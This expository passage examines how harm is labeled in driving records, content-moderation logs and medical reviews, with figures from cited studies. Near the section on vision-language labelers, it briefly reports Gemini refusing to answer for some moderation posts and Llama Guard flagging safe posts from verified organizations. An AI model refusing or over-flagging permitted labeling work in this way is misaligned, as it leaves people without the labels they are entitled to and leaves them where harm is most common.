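Many cars now brake on their own, and the European Union has required automatic emergency braking in newly registered cars since July 2024. Each activation could serve as a danger label if the braking was justified. Betschinske and Peters found no settled meaning of "justified" in earlier work. Some engineers judge the braking by whether the driver would have wanted it, others by whether the situation was critical by some measure, and others by whether a collision would have followed without it.

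They based an automatic rule on the last of these. The rule projects where the car would have gone without braking, using its recorded path and its acceleration when the system predicted the collision, and moves the other road user as recorded. It labels the activation correct if their outlines overlap. Of the 204 events left after suspected data faults were removed, only 36 passed this test. By this standard, more than four in five activations were false alarms, even though all of them had met a time-to-collision threshold.

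Three labelers with a background in automotive engineering then judged the events from overhead replays. They rated on a five-point scale whether they would have wanted the car to brake, whether the situation was critical, whether a collision would have followed, and whether the activation was correct overall. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two labelers and ordered scales:

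alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Agreement among the labelers (alpha) was 0.697 for the overall verdict and ranged from 0.642 to 0.711 across the four questions. By convention, values from 0.67 to 0.80 are acceptable and higher values are strong. All three labelers gave the same overall answer in 73% of events. The replays showed only boxes moving on a plane, so a view from the driver's seat might have improved agreement.

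The labelers then saw the rule's verdict and rated whether they agreed with it. This time their answers were identical in 76% of events, but alpha was only 0.120. Nearly all of the answers were "strongly agree", so most of these matches would be expected by chance.

The labelers also missed some of what they had been told to look for. In 38 events, a data fault made the recorded outlines of two road users overlap although they had not collided. Individual labelers flagged from 50% to 97% of these events, and all three missed the same one. This shows that a unanimous label can be wrong, although the labelers missed a data fault here and not a danger.

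When the labelers doubted the rule, they had good reasons. At least one labeler was neutral or disagreed on 15 of the 168 events that the rule classified as false alarms, and all 15 involved a close pass, often of a pedestrian or cyclist. At least one labeler was also neutral or disagreed on 21 of the 36 activations that the rule classified as correct. In 18 of those 21, a slight change in acceleration would have avoided the collision.

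Betschinske and Peters call their rule conservative because it is meant to classify an activation as unnecessary when the case is doubtful. That makes sense for testing a braking system, where the concern is a car that brakes for no reason. The rule is not conservative for cost labels, because an unnecessary activation counts as no danger, so any real harm among the doubtful cases is missed.

### Takeovers and disengagements

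When a safety driver takes control of an automated car, engineers call it a takeover or a disengagement. Giving every takeover a safety cost of 1 would mislabel some of them, because drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to danger. Nobody can observe what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over.

In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to sort the takeovers automatically. They used 2,843 disengagements of robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt representative cases in a simulator. Their method uses a model trained on the driving program's past experience to predict where each nearby road user will be one second later. A road user's behavior counts as unusual if the model assigned its actual position a probability below 0.01%. The method treats the period from the first unusual moment until the driver steps in as the cause of the takeover. If no nearby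 road user behaved unusually, the method labels the takeover "casual" and discards it.

This makes sense for finding new situations to train on, but it would produce poor safety labels. A pedestrian who is crossing normally is easy to predict, so if the car brakes too late for one, the method may discard a takeover that prevented an injury. It is also designed to discard takeovers caused by objects that the car's sensors missed, such as debris on the road, which is dangerous even though the driving program may not be at fault.

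Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 frames of ordinary driving, which they assumed to be casual takeovers, and it labeled 92.5% of them casual. That result implies a false-alarm rate of 7.5% on ordinary driving, but it doesn't show how many dangerous takeovers the method would discard.

Their training results help more in deciding where a cost belongs. When they started the training scenarios at the moment of the takeover, the policy hardly improved, because the mistake had usually happened earlier. When they used the starting point their method identified, the policy passed 82% of simulated tests with pedestrians or cyclists and 81% of those with a car cutting in, compared with 55% and 58% from simply replaying the recordings. A takeover can therefore be a reasonable sign that something went wrong and still be the wrong step to penalize. The same problem arises when one stop signal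 has to supply the costs for a whole episode.

The size of the penalty also matters. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, had one experienced driver supervise a simulated car and take the wheel when it got into danger. In one version, every takeover carried a fixed penalty of 1, and the car learned to stay at its starting point. It completed 2% of its test drives, compared with 85% for the full method. Huang and colleagues suspect that badly timed takeovers caused this. But staying put is also an easy way to avoid the penalty, because the driver has no reason to take over a parked car. They ran this version only once, and their method gave no reward for reaching the destination, so a constrained policy that earns reward for progress might not fail the same way.

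Their full method instead sets the cost by how far the car's action pointed away from the human's:

cost = 1 − cos(angle between the two actions)

An action here combines steering with acceleration or braking. The cost is 0 if the car's action and the human's point the same way and 2 if they are opposite, and it applies only at the first step of a takeover. The car is therefore penalized for accelerating when the human brakes, but the formula doesn't include how strong the actions are. A car that brakes gently while the human brakes as hard as possible gets a cost of 0, although that difference could determine whether the car hits somebody.

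### Scores for paths that nobody drove

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public Waymo dataset of rare and difficult situations, such as construction zones, animals on the road and cyclists losing control. Waymo's raters judged what a car could have done in each 20-second clip.

A rater watches the whole clip and picks the earliest frame in which the critical event is visible. A computer model proposes up to 64 paths for the five seconds that follow, and software narrows them to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The rater chooses three. One must be a good response, and the other two should be different and possibly worse. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or poor efficiency. Raters may subtract more if several faults occur together. The released scores cover the 479 clips in the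 dataset's validation set.

Since the raters compare several responses to the same situation, their scores depend less on how dangerous the situation already was. A physiological limit in a hospital log doesn't separate the effect of treatment from how sick the patient already was. But the raters' scores would need a lot of work before anyone could use them as costs. A path with one safety fault loses 2 points and scores 8, and so does a harmless path that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress. A safety cost would have to use only the safety judgment, and setting a budget would also require knowing how much harm a lost point represents.

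Most of the scores also can't be checked against an outcome, because the car never drove those paths. Raters see each path next to the recorded movements of the other road users, who do not respond to it. If a path cuts in front of another car, the rater has to guess whether that car's driver would have braked. The raters also know how the real scene unfolded, and people tend to rate risk higher once they have seen an accident. Finally, the paths are selected for variety, so an average of the scores would not estimate how dangerous any driver or policy is.

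Xu and colleagues use the scores to grade new driving programs, but their method loses further safety information. A predicted path gets the full score of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. At speeds of 11 meters per second or more, this means being within 1 meter sideways and 4 meters lengthwise after three seconds. A path that runs a meter nearer to a cyclist than the rated one can therefore get the same perfect score. Paths far from all three rated ones get the minimum score of 4, whether they are harmless or would hit somebody.

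### Automatic labels against a human's

*Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (Asodia, Dagda and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to label pedestrian crossings automatically, because rating every frame by hand takes a lot of work. A neural network marks which pixels in a camera image belong to people, vehicles, road and crosswalks. A written rule then adds points for a pedestrian on the road, a partly hidden crosswalk or a pedestrian who has just disappeared from view, and labels the frame unsafe if the total is high enough.

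In simulation, the car trained on these labels with the best of three learning algorithms completed between 91% and 100% of its drives without a collision or timeout, depending on the traffic and how much of the crosswalk was hidden. Asodia and colleagues then applied the rule to 1,315 frames recorded by a real Audi and compared the results with the labels of one human annotator, who marked frames where the car should yield or take care.

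| | Annotator: unsafe | Annotator: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: unsafe | 92 | 235 | 327 |
| Rule: safe | 226 | 762 | 988 |
| Total | 318 | 997 | 1,315 |

The rule and the annotator mostly flagged different frames, although their totals were similar, at 327 unsafe frames for the rule and 318 for the annotator. (The paper also gives 341 for the rule, which doesn't fit its other figures.) The rule flagged 29% of the frames that the annotator called unsafe and 24% of those that the annotator called safe. Kappa, calculated from the table, is about 0.05, which means their agreement was close to chance.

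Some of the disagreements were the annotator's mistakes. In one frame, the rule detected a pedestrian behind a road sign whom the annotator had missed. In another, the rule missed a clearly visible pedestrian, possibly because painted road markings interfered with its test of whether the person was standing on the road. Asodia and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive because they had little data and a single annotator. Still, it is a reason not to judge labels by how well a policy trained on them performs in simulation, since these labels had done well there.

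### Official crash and disengagement records

Governments also collect driving records, which usually document the harm better than the driving. Ali and colleagues describe two US databases built from police reports. One covers the roughly 32,000 fatal crashes a year from 2010 to 2019, and the other is a yearly sample of about 51,000 from about 6.1 million crashes of all kinds. Both include vehicle types, maneuvers and road conditions, but neither continuously records how the vehicles moved, so a learner can't recover the sequence of states and actions that led to a crash.

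A separate federal order, issued in 2021, covers automated cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or with driver assistance that still needs human supervision. *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, a 2025 legal note on Mondaq, lists the conditions. The system must have been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, and the crash must have killed someone, sent someone to the hospital or involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, from the summary site PolicyRisk, adds air bag deployment to the list of qualifying outcomes. The 30-second window is useful for labeling because the crash stays in the record even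 if someone takes over just before impact.

The order was due to expire in April 2026. NHTSA asked in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* for approval to reinstate the reporting for three years with some changes. The public had until June 25, 2026 to comment.

Crash records leave out dangers that did not end in a crash. Waymo says its cars' freeway incidents caused no collisions. If so, crash records would not include the drives into work zones that led California to bar the cars. They also leave out the uneventful drives an analyst would need to estimate how often a given maneuver leads to harm.

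Disengagement reports capture some of what crash reports miss. California's testing rules, adopted in the 2010s, required companies to report each year how often the automated system failed or a test driver needed to take control for safety. These events are also rare. Zhou and colleagues cite a US average of 47,000 kilometers between disengagements. Someone at the company has to decide whether safety required each takeover, much as Zhou and colleagues' method classifies some takeovers as casual. A low count may mean that the cars drove well, the drivers were slow to step in, or the company judged many takeovers unnecessary.

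## How is harm labeled in content moderation logs?

Social media platforms routinely label posts, so their logs contain millions of judgments about harm. Bluesky, a social network with about 41 million users at the end of 2025, publishes its labels, so outside researchers have been able to check them. But posts that filters and moderators miss go unlabeled, and the labeling rules change over time.

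### What each stage records

Bluesky sends every uploaded image and video to Hive, a commercial classifier (Bluesky, 2026). Hive scores each image from 0 to 1 on 128 visual classes, and Bluesky's software turns some of these scores into labels. For example, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that adds a "self-harm" label when the relevant score reaches 0.96. A harmless photo with an insulting caption would pass because the classifier does not score the caption.

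A user then reports the post. AT Protocol's *Report-Based Moderation in Ozone* (2026) explains how the moderation tool handles the report from there.

| Stage | What the log gains | Weakness as a cost label |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic filter | A label and its time | A missing label may only mean that no rule covers the image |
| User report | A reason, a comment and a time | Exists only if somebody saw the post and objected |
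| Queue | A priority score and a waiting time | Contains no verdict |
| Human review | The moderator's name, notes, and any escalation or closure without action | One verdict can close many reports |
| Action | A label or a takedown | Records a broken rule, not the harm |
| Appeal | A label reversed or left in place | Exists only if the author objects |

A closure without action is the nearest thing to a "safe" label. The public record lists only the labels that Bluesky applied or reversed, so an outsider can't tell whether a moderator cleared a post or never opened it. Older internal logs may be little better, because moderators found it hard to trace how a report led to a decision before the new version of the tool began to roll out in May 2026.

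### Views as a cost

At each step, the platform knows a post's content, its reports and its views so far. It can leave the post up, add a warning, remove it or send it to a reviewer. A simple constrained version of the problem is

maximize E[posts kept up] subject to E[views of violating posts] ≤ d

*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) also treats moderation as a sequence of decisions, but uses weights instead of a budget. Its simulated moderator receives a penalty equal to the squared distance between each property of the platform, such as the amount of harmful content, and its target. Unless the target for harm is zero, the penalty is the same for falling below it as for exceeding it by the same amount, whereas a budget doesn't penalize harm below its limit.

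Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, use views as the cost when they study the order in which reviewers should open posts:

predicted cost of a post = probability that it violates the rules × views before review

Gocmen and colleagues label a post's cost as the probability that it violates the rules times the views it gets before review, or by the end of the study period if nobody reviews it. This cost is easy to split into hourly steps, because each hour's cost is the probability times that hour's views. A post with a 30% chance of violating the rules and 2,000 views before review has a predicted cost of 600. The review then shows whether the actual cost was 2,000 or 0. Gocmen and colleagues use the prediction because nobody can observe the actual cost of an unreviewed post. The probability usually comes from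 a machine learning model, so any error in the model also affects the cost label.

Removal creates a second gap in the log. If a post that would have had 50,000 views is taken down after 2,000, the log doesn't show the 48,000 views that were prevented. When a filter acts within seconds, the recorded cost is close to zero, so the most obvious violations can look like the least harmful posts. A constrained policy trained on these costs could learn that leaving them up is safe. An analyst has to estimate the missing views from similar posts that stayed up.

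Gocmen and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating a review queue using view histories from real YouTube videos and invented violation probabilities. Their rule for ordering the queue reduced predicted violating views by at least 3.6% compared with existing practice, but they did not test whether the labels are right.

Counting views also treats a thousand views of a rude reply the same as a thousand views of a death threat, unless the analyst adds weights. It leaves out social harms that no single post causes.

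### Posts that nobody reviews

In 2017, Lakkaraju and colleagues gave the name "selective labels problem" to cases where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone gets to see. A court, for example, learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge grants release. A platform learns whether a post breaks the rules only if someone or something checks it. Across a whole log,

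violation rate = (share reviewed × rate among reviewed posts) + (share not reviewed × rate among the rest)

The log doesn't record what share of unlabeled posts violate the rules, and even a small share can mean many missed violations. Bluesky labels about 1% of posts, so if 1% of the rest violate the rules, the unlabeled posts contain about as many violations as the labeled ones.

Training a cost model only on reviewed posts doesn't solve the problem, because those posts aren't representative of all posts. According to Gocmen and colleagues, platforms order their review queues by the predicted probability of a violation, or by that probability multiplied by recent or expected views. Either way, a harmful post that the platform's model wrongly rates as safe goes to the back of the queue, so the log contains few examples of the mistakes that a new cost model most needs to learn from.

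Platforms can avoid this selection by labeling a random sample, much like an audit sample. Meta estimates prevalence, meaning how common violations are, by labeling samples of content (*Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024*, 2024). Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15–0.16%, down from 0.19–0.20%. At that level, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about 15 violations, so the samples have to be large. The estimate can show whether a platform as a whole is within its budget, but it doesn't provide labels for posts outside the sample.

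The estimate also depends on the people who label the sample. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflows. Under a limit of 0.08%, Instagram would have gone from compliance to violation even if users had seen the same content. Meta also plans to use AI in measuring prevalence. If similar models remove posts and measure what is left, a type of harm that both miss will be absent from both the removal log and the prevalence estimate.

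### Bluesky's labels, checked by hand

Singh and colleagues collected 10.7 million labels that Bluesky applied to posts in 2025. The table shows how long after posting the labels arrived, and how often human annotators agreed that the labeled post was unsafe.

| Label | Median delay | 95% arrived within | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | 5.5 seconds | 55 seconds | 100% |
| Sexual | 6.2 seconds | 2.7 minutes | 86% |
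| Graphic media | 4.9 seconds | 52 minutes | 80% |
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 10 days | 92% |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 52 days | 51% |
| Threat | 10.8 days | 59 days | 89% |
| Intolerant | 13.0 days | 80 days | 67% |

The delays fit Bluesky's own figures, in which automated systems apply 95% of all labels but moderators apply every "rude", "threat" and "intolerant" label. An analyst who exports the log a week after the posts went up will find fewer than half of the "threat" labels that those posts eventually receive, and the posts not yet labeled will look safe. Waiting 80 days would catch about 95% of the "intolerant" labels, but that figure excludes posts that never get one.

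For the last column, two of the paper's authors judged 1,000 labeled posts, and a third settled their disagreements. They found 83.7% of the posts unsafe. The sample gave nine labels equal weight, although "porn" alone accounts for 7.4 million of the labels. Weighting each result by how often Bluesky uses the label raises the unsafe share to about 95%.

The low figure for "rude" may not be the moderators' fault. Nearly all of these posts were replies, and the moderators may have been able to read the surrounding conversation, which the annotators did not see. Other labels were more clearly wrong. When some users posted an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back to protest the erasure of slavery from history, Bluesky labeled the posts "self-harm".

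### How much harm the labels miss

The same three people also judged 1,000 random posts. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) combines both samples with two others in a benchmark called ModerationBench.

| Sample of 1,000 posts | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% |
| Labeled by Bluesky | 83.7% |
| Unlabeled, but similar to labeled posts | 34.6% |
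| From verified organizations | 0% |

Across all 4,000 posts, the two main annotators had a kappa of 0.813. That overstates how well they would agree on ordinary posts, because 30% of the posts in the benchmark are unsafe. On the random posts, they at first disagreed about 31, more than the 27 that ended up as unsafe. Even if both had flagged all 27, kappa for this sample would have been only about 0.62.

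Bluesky had labeled 6 of the 27 unsafe posts in the random sample, for a missed-harm rate of 78%. It had labeled 6 of the 10 posts with kinds of harm that it labels automatically and none of the other 17. Because the sample has so few unsafe posts, the 95% interval is wide, from about 58% to 91%.

The total number of posts gives a steadier estimate. From March to December 2025, the researchers collected 1.14 billion posts, of which Bluesky had labeled 11.9 million. If 2.7% of the posts were unsafe, there were about 31 million unsafe ones. If 95% of the labels were right, Bluesky found about 11 million of these and missed 20 million, or 63%. Allowing for sampling error in the 2.7%, the missed-harm rate is between about 45% and 75%. This estimate is lower because the random sample happened to have a smaller share of labeled posts (0.6%) than the full collection (1.0%).

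"Unsafe" here means that a post should carry a label under Bluesky's rules, so the 20 million figure does not count injuries. Bluesky allows consensual adult content, for example, if it is labeled. Bluesky may also miss a smaller share of violating views than of violating posts, because widely seen posts are more likely to attract a report.

Some of the misses come from fixed thresholds. Singh and colleagues ran 336 unlabeled images that resembled labeled ones through a reconstruction of Bluesky's filter. The filter passed 289 of them, and annotators judged 36 of those unsafe. In 22 cases a relevant score had come fairly close to its threshold, and in the other 14 Hive had detected something that Bluesky's software has no rule for. An image that scores 0.89 for sexual activity, just under the limit of 0.90, gets the same treatment as one that scores 0.10. An analyst with the raw scores could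 use them to estimate risk instead of relying on the yes-or-no labels.

### Vision-language models as labelers

A vision-language model takes both text and images as input, so it could judge the insulting caption that Hive ignores. Majumdar and colleagues gave several of these models Bluesky's policy and had them label the benchmark. The results for random posts follow.

| Labeler | Flags that were right | Missed-harm rate |
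|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55% | 33% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 31% | 42% |
| Bluesky | 100% | 88% |

Bluesky's missed-harm rate is higher here than the 78% above, possibly because the model tests leave out video. The figures are consistent with a set of 24 unsafe posts, 3 of which Bluesky had labeled.

The models missed less harm mainly because they were run on every post, whereas Bluesky's moderators mostly see posts that someone has reported. Checking every post removes one source of selection, but it leads to false alarms, as it did with the hospital screens. On posts that Bluesky had already labeled, 88% of Gemini's flags were right, compared with 55% on random posts, where harm is rare. Gemini wrongly flagged about 13 safe posts in every 1,000, or roughly 15 million if it were run on the whole collection.

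When given only a short definition of each label, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags. Examples of past decisions were less reliable. Showing the models the past cases most similar to each post produced nearly twice as many false alarms as showing them typical examples of each label, and many of the extra false alarms were for rudeness.

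Models built specifically for AI safety did worse. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to detect unsafe prompts and AI responses, flagged 15% of the posts from verified organizations when it used its own categories, although the annotators had found all of them safe. Gemini refused to answer for up to 0.7% of the posts that Bluesky had labeled. Refusals are a small problem overall, but they leave labels missing where harm is most common.

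All these scores measure agreement with annotators who, like the models, saw no surrounding conversation, so they don't show how well a model would judge a reply in context. The right label can also be unclear. When Gemma and another model, Qwen 3.5, gave different labels, two of the paper's authors each chose the better one, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.27). Raters from other backgrounds might differ more.

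An analyst's most practical use of Gemma may be to label a large random sample of posts. The model processed about 49 posts a minute on one graphics processor, so 100,000 posts would take about a day and a half. Human reviewers could then check a smaller sample to estimate the model's error rates.

### Labels that expire when the rules change

A moderation label reflects both a post's content and the rules at the time. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would remove content about QAnon and Antifa when the same post also contains signs of a threat. A post removed before that change may not violate the new rule.

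Changes to categories can also distort a log. In late 2025, Bluesky replaced six broad reasons for reporting a post with 39 specific ones and converted the year's earlier reports to the new system. "Anti-social behavior" became "harassment", which now contains 1.99 million reports. Of these, 1.86 million are in "Harassment-Other", partly because the old reports lacked the detail needed for a more specific category. A cost model trained on the converted data could treat the change in reporting categories as a sudden change in user behavior.

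Report counts can also fall because fewer people see harmful content. In October 2025, Bluesky began to make toxic replies less visible, and daily reports of anti-social behavior fell by about 79%. Bluesky takes the drop as a sign that people encounter less toxicity, which is plausible. But people don't report replies they never see, so the drop doesn't show whether people wrote fewer toxic replies.

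Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, measured how a policy change affects labels. They used 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu about hostility between men and women, which 20 expert moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. Revising the policy to allow certain exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 of these posts, or 20%.

Their method, also called CaseLaw, separates the description of a post from the verdict on it. It works in four steps:

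1. A model extracts the key phrases, main claim, topic and style of each post. This model does not change when the policy does.
2. A search finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of past decisions.
3. Each case votes for its own label, but only if it is similar enough to the new post. If no case qualifies, a person reviews the post.
4. When the rules change, staff update the labels of the affected cases in the library, and later votes follow the new labels.

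After the policy change, CaseLaw's average recall (the share of each risk level that it identified correctly, averaged across levels) fell from 83.9% to 82.8%, while a conventionally trained model's fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. The comparison favors CaseLaw because its library received updated labels. Someone still has to decide which old cases the new rule affects. If the library changed as much as the full set, about 8,000 of its 40,000 cases would need relabeling.

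The same separation would help with safety costs. If a log stores what a post contained and which version of the rules applied, an analyst can recompute the label under the current rules. If the log stores only "removed", someone has to reread the post, if the platform still has it.

### Whether successful appeals can correct the labels

An overturned decision can correct a label without extra annotation, since a second person has already checked the case and found a mistake. However, few users appeal. In 2025, Bluesky applied 16.49 million labels and carried out 2.45 million takedowns, but only 267,509 users appealed at least once. Bluesky correctly concludes that most of its decisions "stand without challenge", but an unchallenged decision can still be wrong.

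Singh and colleagues counted 206,724 reversed labels on posts, about 1.3% of the post labels applied that year. According to the weighted hand check, around 5% of labels were wrong. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, reversals would have fixed only a little over a quarter of the wrong labels.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the first label was a mistake. Bluesky hides user-made lists that have abusive titles, and it removes the label on appeal if the owner rewrites the title, even though the label was right for the original list. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says that the company restores content it removed by mistake "or when circumstances change".

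A post can still be unsafe after a successful appeal. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier Bluesky report that says the label "sexual-figurative", for sexual drawings and similar art, mostly came from appeals against automated labels. The artists had shown that the first category was wrong, but their posts still needed a label. In the hand check, annotators judged 95% of the posts with this label unsafe.

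An invented example shows what appeals can and can't measure. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Users appeal 10% of the wrong removals and 2% of the correct ones. On appeal, reviewers overturn 80% of the wrong removals and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Removals | Appeals | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 100 | 10 | 8 |
| Right removals | 900 | 18 | 0.9 |
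| Total | 1,000 | 28 | 8.9 |

About 90% of the overturned decisions really were mistakes, so changing those labels to "safe" would improve the log, but 92 of the 100 wrong labels would remain. The appeals also don't provide a good estimate of how many removals were wrong. Reviewers overturned 32% of the appeals and 0.9% of all removals, while 10% of removals were actually wrong. If some groups of users appeal more readily than others, the corrections will mostly benefit those groups.

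Appeals against labels and takedowns also can't reveal missed harms, because authors have nothing to appeal when the platform leaves their posts alone. To find those harms, someone has to review a random sample of the posts that stayed up.

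## What changes when the labeler already knows the outcome?

The Maastricht committee knows that every patient whose chart it reviews has died, and Waymo's raters watch each clip to the end before they score what the car could have done. Knowing the outcome can distort a label in two ways. Hindsight bias makes the outcome seem more foreseeable than it was, which mainly affects risk labels because they estimate probability. Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it ended badly, which affects verdicts on the decision itself, such as whether care was adequate. A harm label records what happened, so the labeler has to know the outcome.

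In Baruch Fischhoff's original experiments on hindsight bias, as summarized by the US patient-safety site PSNet, people who learned that an event had occurred came to see it as relatively inevitable. *Hindsight Bias*, a 2012 review by Roese and Vohs, separates three parts of the effect: distorted memories of one's earlier prediction, a changed belief about how likely the event was, and a changed belief about one's ability to predict it. A labeler who never made a prediction cannot misremember one, so the belief about likelihood matters most here.

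The average effect of hindsight bias is modest. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a mean shift of 0.39 standard deviations. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and called the effect small. Their correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a shift of about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two analyses roughly agree.

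### The same decision with different endings

In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors of trainee doctors at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam to score six invented cases from 1 to 10, where 6 is a pass. They wrote a good and a bad ending for each case, and each supervisor read three cases with good endings and three with bad ones. In one case, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung, and the patient either recovers or gets worse because of an undiagnosed clot.

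The average score was 6.26 after a good ending, a pass, and 5.25 after a bad one, a fail. Supervisors also made more criticisms after bad endings (2.35 per case, against 1.80). About 97% of their comments concerned the trainee's reasoning rather than the ending, so someone who read only the comments could easily miss the ending's influence.

The lower score may be the correct one. The trainee makes the same mistake in both versions, and the good ending may have hidden that it deserved a penalty. The experiment also had no group that saw the cases without an ending, so it can't show whether good endings raised the scores or bad endings lowered them.

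In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) asked 191 Dutch physicians, most of them emergency doctors, to rate four cases. They randomly gave each case a good ending, a bad ending or no ending. In a case of abdominal pain, the bad ending had a much larger effect than the good one. With no ending, 84% of physicians judged the care adequate, compared with 88% after a good ending and 44% after a bad one.

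In a chest pain case that the researchers chose as an example of poor care, the figures were 24%, 8% and 5%. The good ending seems to have made poor care look better. This error is at least as serious for cost labels, because a dangerous decision that happened to end well would get too low a cost. In a headache case with excellent care, the ending made no clear difference.

The physicians also estimated how likely a bad outcome had been, which gives a separate measure of hindsight bias. The last column below, calculated from the average estimates, shows how much a bad ending raised the estimate, as a fraction of the gap between the estimate made without an ending and 100%.

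| Case | Good ending | No ending | Bad ending | Fraction moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 7.4% | 6.6% | 8.0% | 0.01 |
| Abdominal pain | 20.0% | 14.9% | 32.4% | 0.21 |
| Trauma | 31.5% | 32.1% | 43.5% | 0.17 |
| Chest pain | 38.2% | 49.2% | 62.2% | 0.26 |

Good endings mostly did not lower the estimates to match. Only the chest pain estimate fell noticeably. The abdominal pain estimate was higher after a good ending than with no ending, although the 95% intervals overlap.

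The classic demonstration of outcome bias is a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey with 20 students. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated one part of it online with 692 people. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition who had an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. They were told either that the operation succeeded or that it failed, and rated the decision to operate from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had.

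*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, included a similar question. The average rating was 1.66 for the successful operation and 0.88 for the failed one, and a later round gave 1.64 and 1.04. The failed operation appears to have had the lower stated death rate here, 2% against 8%, which would make its lower rating even harder to justify.

Most people in Aiyer and colleagues' experiment thought the outcome should count when judging a decision. Only 44 said it should not, and even they rated the decision higher after success (1.71, against 0.96). Labelers asked to rate "decision quality" without a definition may therefore include the result. The severity of the result can also affect the verdict. Van Sassen and colleagues cite a 1991 study in which reviewers judged care inadequate more often when the injury was permanent than when it was temporary. An analyst who multiplied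 those verdicts by severity to get a cost would count severity twice.

Xiang, Zhang and Yan collected videos of automated cars in minor incidents, such as sharp braking or drifting out of a lane, for *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025). They made two versions of each of 40 clips, one complete and one that stopped 0.4 seconds before the incident. Different online raters watched each version, giving 421 valid surveys. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average riskiness rating was 4.01 for the shortened clips and 4.61 for the complete ones.

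This is weaker evidence of hindsight bias than the medical experiments, because the complete clip shows more of the drive as well as the result. A rater who sees the car brake late, for example, has learned something real about the car. The ratings also matched how dangerous an accident would be more closely than how likely it was, so an analyst couldn't treat them as probabilities.

### Why the choice of cases matters

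Suppose that a decision carries a true risk p, and that a reviewer who knows the outcome moves a fraction b of the way from p toward it, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0:

score after harm = p + b(1 − p)
score after no harm = p − bp

Harm follows in a share p of the cases, so the average score over all cases is

p[p + b(1 − p)] + (1 − p)(p − bp) = p

With p = 0.05 and b = 0.3, the score is too high after harm (0.335) and too low otherwise (0.035). These errors cancel exactly in the average over all cases, but not when reviewers see only some of them. The average then depends on which cases the analyst includes.

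| Cases in the average | Average score |
|---|---|
| Every case | 0.050 |
| Only cases that ended in harm | 0.335 |
| Equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases | 0.185 |
| Every case, but with 0 for each case that ended well | 0.017 |

Organizations often open a review because something went wrong, as in the second row. The apparent risk is then almost seven times the true risk, and a cost model trained on these reviews would rate an ordinary decision as very dangerous. If the analyst instead assumes that every unreviewed case was safe, as in the last row, the same reviews give an apparent risk only a third of the true risk.

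Adding cases that ended well helps only if the analyst also corrects the proportions of harmful and harmless cases. In the third row, weighting the harmful cases by 5% and the harmless ones by 95% brings the average back to 0.05.

Real decisions also differ in risk, and bad outcomes come disproportionately from the riskier ones. If half the decisions carry a risk of 0.01 and half a risk of 0.09, the average is 0.05, but 90% of the harm comes from the riskier half. The average true risk of the decisions that ended in harm is 0.082, so reviewers who saw only those cases would overstate the average risk of all decisions, even without hindsight bias.

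The cancellation also requires reviewers' estimates to shift equally far toward good and bad outcomes, and the Dutch physicians' estimates did not. If the estimates they made without knowing the endings were correct, a review of every chest pain case by physicians who knew the endings would give an average risk of 50.0%, close to the correct 49.2%. For abdominal pain, it would give 21.8% instead of 14.9%. Reviewing every case removes the effect of selection, but some bias may remain.

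### The case for using hindsight

Some dangers become visible only afterwards. Respondents predicted an incident in only 61 of the 189 surveys on Xiang and colleagues' shortened clips, although every drive was less than half a second from one. Labels based only on what people could see at the time would understate such dangers.

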